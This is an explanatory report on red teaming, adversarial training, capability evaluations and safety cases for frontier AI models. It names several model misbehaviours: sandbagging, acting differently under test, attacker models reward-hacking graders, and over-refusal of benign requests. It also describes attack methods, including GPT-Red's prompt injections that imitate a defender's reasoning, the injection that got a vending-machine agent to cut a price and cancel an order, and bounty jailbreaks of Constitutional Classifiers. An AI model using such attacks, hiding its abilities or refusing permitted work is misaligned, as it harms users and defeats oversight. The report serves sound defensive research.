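# How red-team findings feed training fixes, dangerous capability evaluations and safety cases for AI models

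## From a discovered failure to a release decision: terms and steps

Red teaming means attacking or provoking an AI model, or the protections around it, to find failures before other people do. The companies that build large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, do it with their own staff, with outside specialists in fields such as chemistry and computer security, and increasingly with other AI models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also do it. A failure might be a chatbot explaining how to make a poison, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) going somewhere its user told it not to.

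Before a company can decide whether to release a model, people have to work out which of the failures red-teamers found matter, fix what they can, check that the fixes hold, and explain why the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is small enough to accept. A safety case is that explanation written out in full, with the evidence attached.

### Three questions about a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to lower risk. Safety training is a safeguard that changes how the model itself behaves, so that it refuses harmful requests or stays within its permissions. Other safeguards operate outside the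 model. For example, a classifier is a separate model that checks what users type or what the main model writes, and flags or blocks harmful content. Companies also check accounts, isolate the machines that agents work on, and monitor use.

Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses. The refusal is evidence of how the model tends to respond to a direct request. It doesn't establish whether the model could give correct instructions or how much work it would take to get past the refusal.

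Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers usually run them with the safeguards off, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the aim as finding the upper limit of that ability. Testers may use extra training, careful prompting and added tools, as long as the effort matches what some plausible attacker could manage. This effort is called elicitation, and too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. Some of these questions need human subjects. An uplift study might give one group the model and another only a web search, then set both groups the same steps of a laboratory protocol. Uplift is how much more the group with the model achieves.

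A model's tendencies are harder to measure than its capabilities. The tester has to build a situation in which the model might misbehave and see how often it does. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are increasingly likely to identify a task as a test and to act differently in it than they would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can also spoil capability tests if a model deliberately performs below its ability, which is known as sandbagging.

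Red teamers who look for jailbreaks are mostly testing how hard the safeguards are to defeat. They need the safeguards switched on and need to test again whenever the developer retrains the model, changes a safeguard or adds a tool.

The result of the capability evaluation determines how strong the safeguards must be. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's rules require stronger safeguards or a halt, and a safety framework is the document in which the developer publishes those rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contains the relevant passages from a dozen companies. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI's rules forbid releasing such a model until safeguards have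 sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, the rules also require safeguards during development.

In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for its hacking ability. It then added deployment safeguards, started a Trusted Access programme and published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the same month. Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyber capability, so the result triggered nothing under it.

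### What a safety case contains

Writers on AI borrowed the safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, which wants proof that the equipment it buys is safe. The Ministry's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument and evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe, but only for "a given application in a given environment". This wording appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry's guidance for its own projects, and AISI uses the same wording for AI.

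*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits the definition into four parts: objective, argument, evidence and scope. The objective states what "safe enough" means. In the paper's worked sketch, the model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, make the objective true. Evidence is whatever supports the smallest claims, such as evaluation reports, expert consultation, a report from outside red teamers, or a forecast of how much users might improve the model after release. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The sketch covers one particular model, open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant that flags suspicious use to staff. It also allows for a year of expected improvement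 in the prompts and tools people build around the model. Once improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

The one-in-ten-million figure is an illustration. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use a looser standard, such as staying under a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks still typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. The burden of proof does carry over from other industries. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and showing that the customary tests were run isn't enough to overturn that assumption, because the claim is about the outcome.

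The argument can take several forms. An inability argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm even if it tries, so it depends on the capability evaluations. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of causing it. A developer can also argue from the model's tendencies that it reliably won't cause the harm, or rely on another AI system that has checked it. Buhl and colleagues predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on inability arguments, which would stop working as models improved, leaving developers with kinds of argument that nobody had yet stress-tested in the real world.

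A safety framework covers all of a company's most advanced models, while a safety case covers one system. The case also has to defend the framework. If a company calls a model safe because it stayed under a threshold, the case must give reasons to think that models under that threshold are safe. Usually the developer's staff write the case, reviewers look for flaws in it, and an executive, board or regulator decides. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that, with schedules tight and AI generating some of the documents, the existence of a safety case may no longer show that the people deciding understand it.

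### Early history

Red-team results became public data in 2022, when Anthropic released nearly 39,000 attacks that crowdworkers had written against its models. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 followed that summer with counts. Kaur (2026) recounts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that evaluators judged the response more harmful than a stock refusal for four of 328 prompts kept out of training. The first safety framework came in September 2023. The UK government described much the same scheme in a paper on emerging practice, with risk thresholds fixed in advance, a committed response at each one, and readiness to pause if the response wasn't in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

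Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In January 2005 the Ministry of Defence revised its standard to stop dictating specific processes and make suppliers argue their own case (Hamilton, *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*). The first papers to apply safety cases to the most capable AI models appeared in 2024, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, and AISI made the idea a research programme the same year. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think part of the method was lost when it was applied to AI. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and flight tests are only part of the proof. AI developers, in their view, tend to wait until release and then argue that they looked for problems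 and found none, which risks "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Buhl and colleagues did tell developers to sketch the case before a training run begins and to keep updating it after release, so the criticism applies less to their paper than to some of the later work.

### One jailbreak, four routes

In a hypothetical case, a chemist on contract to an AI company finds a way of framing requests that gets a new model to give correct advice on making a toxic agent, some weeks before the model's release. Her colleagues try the same method, and it works most of the time. They find the model's advice clearly more useful than what a search engine turns up.

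The obvious response is a training fix called adversarial training, in which the developer collects the jailbreak and many variations on it and trains the model to refuse them all. This makes models harder to misuse, but robustness problems persist. A model can learn to refuse a form of words without learning to avoid the harm behind it, a difference Kaur describes as behavioural versus structural safety. So the developer needs a held-out test of attacks that were not used in training and preferably came from other people. It also needs to check that the model will still help a student with ordinary chemistry. Even a good fix changes only what the model tends to do. The model probably still has the harmful knowledge, and methods for removing it, known as unlearning, have so far been fragile.

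The company can also change the outer safeguards. It might train its classifier on the chemist's transcripts, limit some topics to verified accounts, or have its monitoring flag similar conversations. This approach is called defence in depth, and it uses several independent layers so that if one fails, another still holds. The company has to check that the layers are independent, because a framing that gets past the model could easily get past a classifier trained on similar examples. Filters also need extra computing and have their own weaknesses. The company can make the same kinds of changes after release. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine an incident team facing a jailbreak posted on social media. The team checks the safety case from launch to see whether the existing safeguards already cover it.

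The finding can also change the tests. The chemist's jailbreak and its variants may join a standing set of attacks on this model and its successors, as a new safeguard evaluation that measures systematically what the chemist found by hand. More worryingly, the capability evaluation may have been too easy. If it put the model below the chemistry threshold, but a novice could now use the advice the chemist obtained, the evaluators probably didn't elicit enough of the model's capability. They then have to rerun the evaluation with more effort, and perhaps add an uplift study. If the new results put the model over the threshold, the framework's stronger safeguards apply, whether or not the original jailbreak has been fixed.

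Finally, the finding may be a defeater, which *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines as any factor, condition or event that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. The paper names red teaming as one way to discover defeaters. In its example, unexpected turbulence higher up is a defeater for the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Under *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building and checking safety arguments, a defeater must itself be defeated. Either closer analysis shows that it does not undermine the claim, or the developer changes the system or the argument until it no longer applies.

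How much of the safety case has to change depends on what it argued. Suppose the company made an inability argument, that the model can't give useful help with chemical weapons. The chemist's transcript contradicts this, and the training fix doesn't restore the argument, because a model that declines to give advice is still able to. The company now needs an argument about safeguards, with new evidence. Suppose instead that the company had already relied on safeguards and claimed that an expert would need at least a month to defeat them. A jailbreak that took the chemist an afternoon disproves that claim. If it took her until the end of a three-month contract, the claim might still hold.

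If one step in a safety case fails, every claim that depends on it loses support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Seven judgements support the claim. If all of them must hold and they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the claim reaches 95 percent confidence only if each judgement has about 99.3 percent (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95). Small doubts about each step in a long argument can therefore add up to substantial doubt about its conclusion. The exact totals shouldn't be taken too literally, because the judgements are rarely independent and every extra step lowers the score, even if a more careful author added it.

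### What a failure refutes and what a clean search supports

One working jailbreak disproves the claim that no jailbreak gets dangerous chemistry out of the model, but no number of failed attempts can prove that claim. Kaur similarly argues that a harmful output testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model has that capability, but that a clean test doesn't show that other approaches would also fail.

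A search that finds no failure supports safety in proportion to its chance of finding the failure if it existed, and that chance shrinks as the failure gets rarer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that red teaming is good at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes misses them, and it is especially difficult where several AI agents interact. The make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available can all alter the result. AISI therefore wants a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the red team was skilled enough and had a real incentive to succeed. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives its red team extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. It also recommends keeping the team apart from the people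 who build the mitigations so that they don't share blind spots.

Kaur would add a control that few developers report, which is to run the same search on a model known to have the dangerous ability and see how often the testers find it. "Our red team found no universal jailbreak" means little unless the reader knows who looked, for how long, with what access, and whether they would have found one if it existed.

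## Training on the attacks that red teams find: GPT-Red and GPT-6 Astra

Adversarial training needs many different attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI partly addressed this in earlier research by having GPT-4T brainstorm harmful goals and rewarding a second model for finding varied ways to get ChatGPT to meet them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of this approach. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to attack other models, then used its attacks as training data for GPT-5.6, the company's mid-2026 model family.

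GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. An indirect injection is hidden in material that an agent reads, and a direct one is a message the user types to override the developer's rules. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, though less.

### How an attack becomes training data

The practice takes place in simulated tasks, most of which OpenAI adapted from the tasks it already used to teach its models useful work. One round goes roughly like this:

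1. The training program picks a task, a model to act as defender, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak private data. It also picks one place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, for instance a single search result. GPT-Red can change nothing else.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees what the defender did, revises the draft and tries again, then submits a final version.
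3. Automated checks look for attacks that break the rules of the scenario. These earn nothing.
4. The defender meets the final attack partway through its task and carries on from there. Graders check whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the job its user had asked for.
5. Both models learn from the result through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Then another round begins, against a defender that is now a little harder to fool.

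The defender has to complete its task because a model that gave up whenever it saw something odd would be very hard to attack but not very useful. In the jailbreak tasks, a grader scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI discards attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for, say, a translation.

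The graders make mistakes, and attackers find them. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models often exploited ambiguous rules, which led the grading code to mark a defender as failing when it had arguably done nothing wrong. This is reward hacking by the attacker, and a defender trained on such labels learns to avoid harmless behavior.

In controlled runs with a smaller defender, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell once the defender learned to resist that approach. The attacker first used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. It later learned to plant text that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender acted on this text as if it were its own. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one. An attacker with only one opponent tended to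 settle on a single narrow method, so OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defenders.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent commercial model. It then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because it is designed to be good at finding attacks.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public competition organised by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the post announcing the system, it found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, against 13 percent for the humans. The gap is big, but the test was narrow because the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still come up with whole kinds of attack that GPT-Red would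 not. GPT-Red also carried out one attack outside the laboratory. After practising on a simulation, it got the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

### Does the training only patch known attacks?

Training on GPT-Red's attacks might teach a model to recognise those attacks and little else, and some of OpenAI's most striking results don't rule this out. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. However, GPT-Red and its predecessors specialised in such attacks and supplied the training data, so a model that had only learned to recognise them would show the same improvement.

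The held-out tests are more informative. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and left coding agents out of the injection training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89 percent in its best. Its training therefore carried over, though imperfectly, to stronger attacks and to a kind of work it hadn't been trained to defend. All the attacks, in both training and testing, came from GPT-Red.

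OpenAI changed the attacker for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Released in September 2026, it was the first OpenAI model rated Critical for hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacker models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The test covers the model without the classifiers that surround it in use.

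OpenAI published only combined scores for the two halves, but these limit how high or low the scores on the held-out half could be. Astra refused 97.3 percent of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if all its failures were in the held-out half, it refused at least 94.6 percent of that half. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family, refused 5.8 percent overall, so it can't have refused more than 11.6 percent of the held-out half. The last two columns below show these limits for each category.

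| Type of prompt | Sol refused, all prompts | Astra refused, all prompts | Sol, held-out half, at most | Astra, held-out half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 11.6% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 20.6% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 100% | 83.0% |

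In biology, Astra improved greatly against an attacker it had never trained on, no matter how the failures were split between the held-out half and the other half. In cyber, the totals are consistent with no improvement on the held-out half, but only if the split was very uneven.

The size of the jump may also overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI had told the attackers to break earlier GPT models, which is partly why Sol scores so badly, and the prompts were never adjusted to Astra's weaknesses. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test, against held-out attackers that converse with the model and change tactics as they go. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones in training. This result can't be attributed entirely to GPT-Red, because Astra also differs from Sol in its pre-training data and in how OpenAI graded its reinforcement learning.

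OpenAI also keeps old jailbreaks and tries them again on each new model. Software engineers call this regression testing, and it catches old faults that have come back. OpenAI ran these tests with Astra's other safeguards switched on and found no material regressions. Earlier cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on the benchmark it used. Searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for those. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

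The training therefore blocks more than the attacks the model has already seen. Variations on those attacks fail, unfamiliar attackers do much worse than before, and some of the protection extends to new kinds of task. But the training did not eliminate the broader class of failure, since a determined search for new attacks still succeeded.

### In-house attacks and outside attacks

OpenAI also ran GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections against Astra, which resisted 99.79 percent of attempts, up from 96.23 percent for Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent, a roughly 18-fold drop. Greater general ability probably doesn't explain much of Sol's own resistance, because the smaller GPT-5.6 models did slightly better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates of 3.32 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94 percent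 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Astra had trained on attacks from the GPT-Red programme, though, so this test probably favoured it. Gray Swan tested it with 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. The improvement is clear but much smaller than OpenAI measured with its own attacker.

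Even Gray Swan's test may not be entirely independent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these competitions, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against every model. Afterwards the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, to help improve those models. If they also did this in 2026, OpenAI may already have had some of the 1,810 attacks.

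### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

OpenAI's 0.21 percent is a failure rate per attempt, and Gray Swan's 8.5 percent covers 15 attempts. Comparing them takes a little arithmetic. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

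1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Setting this equal to 8.5 percent with *k* = 15 gives a *p* of about 0.6 percent for Astra, and Sol's 27.0 percent gives about 2.1 percent. On these assumptions, Astra fails about three and a half times less often per attempt than Sol, compared with 18 times less often against GPT-Red. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks differ in difficulty, but it fits the suspicion that a fix works best against the attacker used to develop it.

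By the same formula, even a 0.6 percent success rate per attempt would give an attacker who made 100 attempts about a 45 percent chance of getting through at least once.

However, the formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard, and they aren't. If 8.5 percent of the scenarios always broke on the first attempt and the rest never broke, the success rate would be 8.5 percent after one attempt, 15 attempts or a thousand. The real pattern is somewhere between this and the uniform case. Gray Swan's result is therefore compatible with an average success rate of 0.6 to 8.5 percent on a single attempt and 8.5 to 45 percent after 100 attempts, as long as the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts.

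Attack success rates can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat notes that the rates Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6, for between 1 and 200 attempts, ranged from 0 to 78.6 percent depending on the setting.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In the challenge that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists for November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8 percent of attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 2.8 percent chance, half of the participants would have succeeded within about 25 attempts. Many of those who never succeeded may have given up early, but a skilled minority seems to have made most of the successful attempts.

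Successful attacks also cluster, because people reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. According to Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15 to 50 percent of attacks also work on a different model. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks are a curated selection too, so they don't represent what an ordinary attacker would type on a first try.

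### When no attack succeeds

Testers often report no failures, and the rule of three then gives a rough upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5 percent is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent.

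The rule assumes that future attacks will come from the same source as the ones in the test, and the upper limit it gives can be far too low when they don't. Wallace and colleagues reran the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, and none worked. If the set had contained 1,000 independent attacks, the rule would have put the failure rate below 0.3 percent. But when GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, testing and revising them against the model, a little under 4 percent of its attempts succeeded, more than ten times that limit. The rerun accurately measured how the new model handled old attacks, but it provided very little evidence about how the model would handle an attacker who could study it and adapt.

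A developer who uses a rule-of-three bound in a safety case therefore has to argue that real attackers will resemble the test attackers. Running more trials doesn't support that argument, because a thousand rewordings of one idea are closer to one trial than to a thousand, and the next attacker may try a different idea.

### The cost in refused requests

A model can get a perfect score on any of these jailbreak tests by refusing everything. The safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. When OpenAI announced GPT-Red, it reported that the training had left normal capabilities unaffected and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests, but it gave no figures.

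OpenAI reported that, across its general tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than previous models and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones. In biology, the score for safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 0.943 for Sol to 0.998 for Astra, but the score for answering benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Astra therefore wrongly refused about 2 in 100 benign biology requests, compared with about 1 in 100 for Sol.

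An outside test found a bigger drawback. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tried a version of Astra with its safeguards on. It refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. But it also refused 4.7 percent of benign requests, up from 1 percent for Sol. At that rate, a biologist who asks dozens of questions a day would regularly run into wrongful refusals. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the extra refusals prevent, which these percentages don't measure.

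OpenAI also admits that some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, its small and cheap model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Similarly, an agent that is overcautious about prompt injection might ignore instructions in a document that its user wanted it to follow. This is another reason for the training to reward the defender for finishing its task.

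### Fixing a new attack quickly

New attacks keep appearing, so the speed of a developer's response also matters. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could defend a model after seeing a single example of each new jailbreak strategy. They had a language model generate many similar attacks from each example, then used these to train a defence. The best method left the main model alone and retrained a classifier that screens incoming requests. It cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the kinds of attack it had seen, and more than 15-fold for a set that differed from them. Defences are often weaker against attacks unlike those they were trained on, but a 15-fold reduction is still a lot of protection for the little work involved.

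In late 2026, pre-release testing led to a fix within weeks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra's successor, which OpenAI released on November 17. One of SecureBio's tests asks for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests even with its outer classifiers off, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably never have noticed the fault. However, SecureBio checked the repaired model with the same test that had exposed the problem, so the result doesn't establish how the model would handle other kinds of requests.

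## Protecting a model against biological misuse: Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, eighteen months before GPT-6.2 Astra, it already relied on safeguards outside the model. This was the first clear case of a developer making a release depend on extra safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, links capability thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier Claude models ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The next level, ASL-3, has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard requires safeguards that make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous ability. The security standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because a thief could run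 them without any external safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

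### Why an unclear result was enough

The policy requires ASL-3 for any model that reaches the threshold or that Anthropic has not shown to be far enough below it. Most of the company's tests were therefore rule-out tests, which a model without the dangerous ability should fail. If a model passes one, the test can no longer rule out the ability, but the model may still lack it. Rule-in tests set a higher bar and usually involve people.

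The uplift trial came closest to the actual threat. According to Anthropic's system card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. A third group, using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42 percent. All participants made critical errors.

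The other results were mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules the ability out, over 80% points to it | 83% and 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A design that both works and evades several screening methods | None |
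| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the model. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

The uplift result was inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close" to the limit that the company couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable, because the ratio would have reached 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25. Anthropic gives a spread of 13 points around both averages. If that is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, a rough 95 percent range for the true ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. The trial clearly showed that the model helped people write better plans, but not whether the uplift was above or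 below 2.8.

The ratio also couldn't have reached the upper bar, because the internet group scored 25 percent and even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4.

The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they became compulsory and to practice running them. It also kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

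### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The main new safeguard was a pair of classifiers that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had developed at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Staff first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and block. Anthropic's post about the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

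A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers of each kind. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates more attacks. Anthropic adds harmless material so that the classifiers also learn what to allow, then trains them on the whole collection. If the threat changes, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples.

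The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier follows the answer as the main model writes it, and at each token (a word or piece of a word) estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops. Because this check runs while the answer is being written, users can still see it appear word by word.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur who gets good advice on only some of them will probably fail at the others. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of succeeding at all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and attackers can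 ask again.

### What each round of attacks changed

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90 percent range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

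The prototype was unusable, though, because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. The most successful attackers had also mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points through volume. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software fault that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

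For the next version, Anthropic expanded the list of harmless content, changed the threshold for blocking, varied the training examples more and used a smaller model. Compared with a model without classifiers, refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computing. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. However, the bounty participants had not attacked this version.

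In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and 339 of them got past the first question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The four needed an average of 50 hours each, and none needed fewer than 33.

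Anthropic could no longer say that thousands of hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, but it now had an estimate of how much work it took to find one. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real weapon-maker couldn't do. Anthropic also deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants had a fixed target.

Shortly before the Opus 4 release, another bounty tested the new ASL-3 classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7. This bounty and other red teaming found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes for them. The bounty then moved to Opus 4, with rewards of $1,500 to $26,000. The top reward equals $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. Anthropic also monitors black markets, since a higher price there could tempt people to sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it.

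### What the safeguards report had to show

Anthropic set out its argument in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It adopted a "largely qualitative" reading of the standard, which required it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build and use a biological weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way. The argument resembles a safety case, but the evidence supports some of its claims much better than others.

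The threat model is based mostly on expert judgement. After consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and others, Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that assumption, a jailbreak that works only briefly would be of limited use. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. In its own uplift trial, participants with Claude wrote much better plans within two days. Having a better plan is still far from having a weapon, but the trial gives some reason to doubt that only prolonged access matters.

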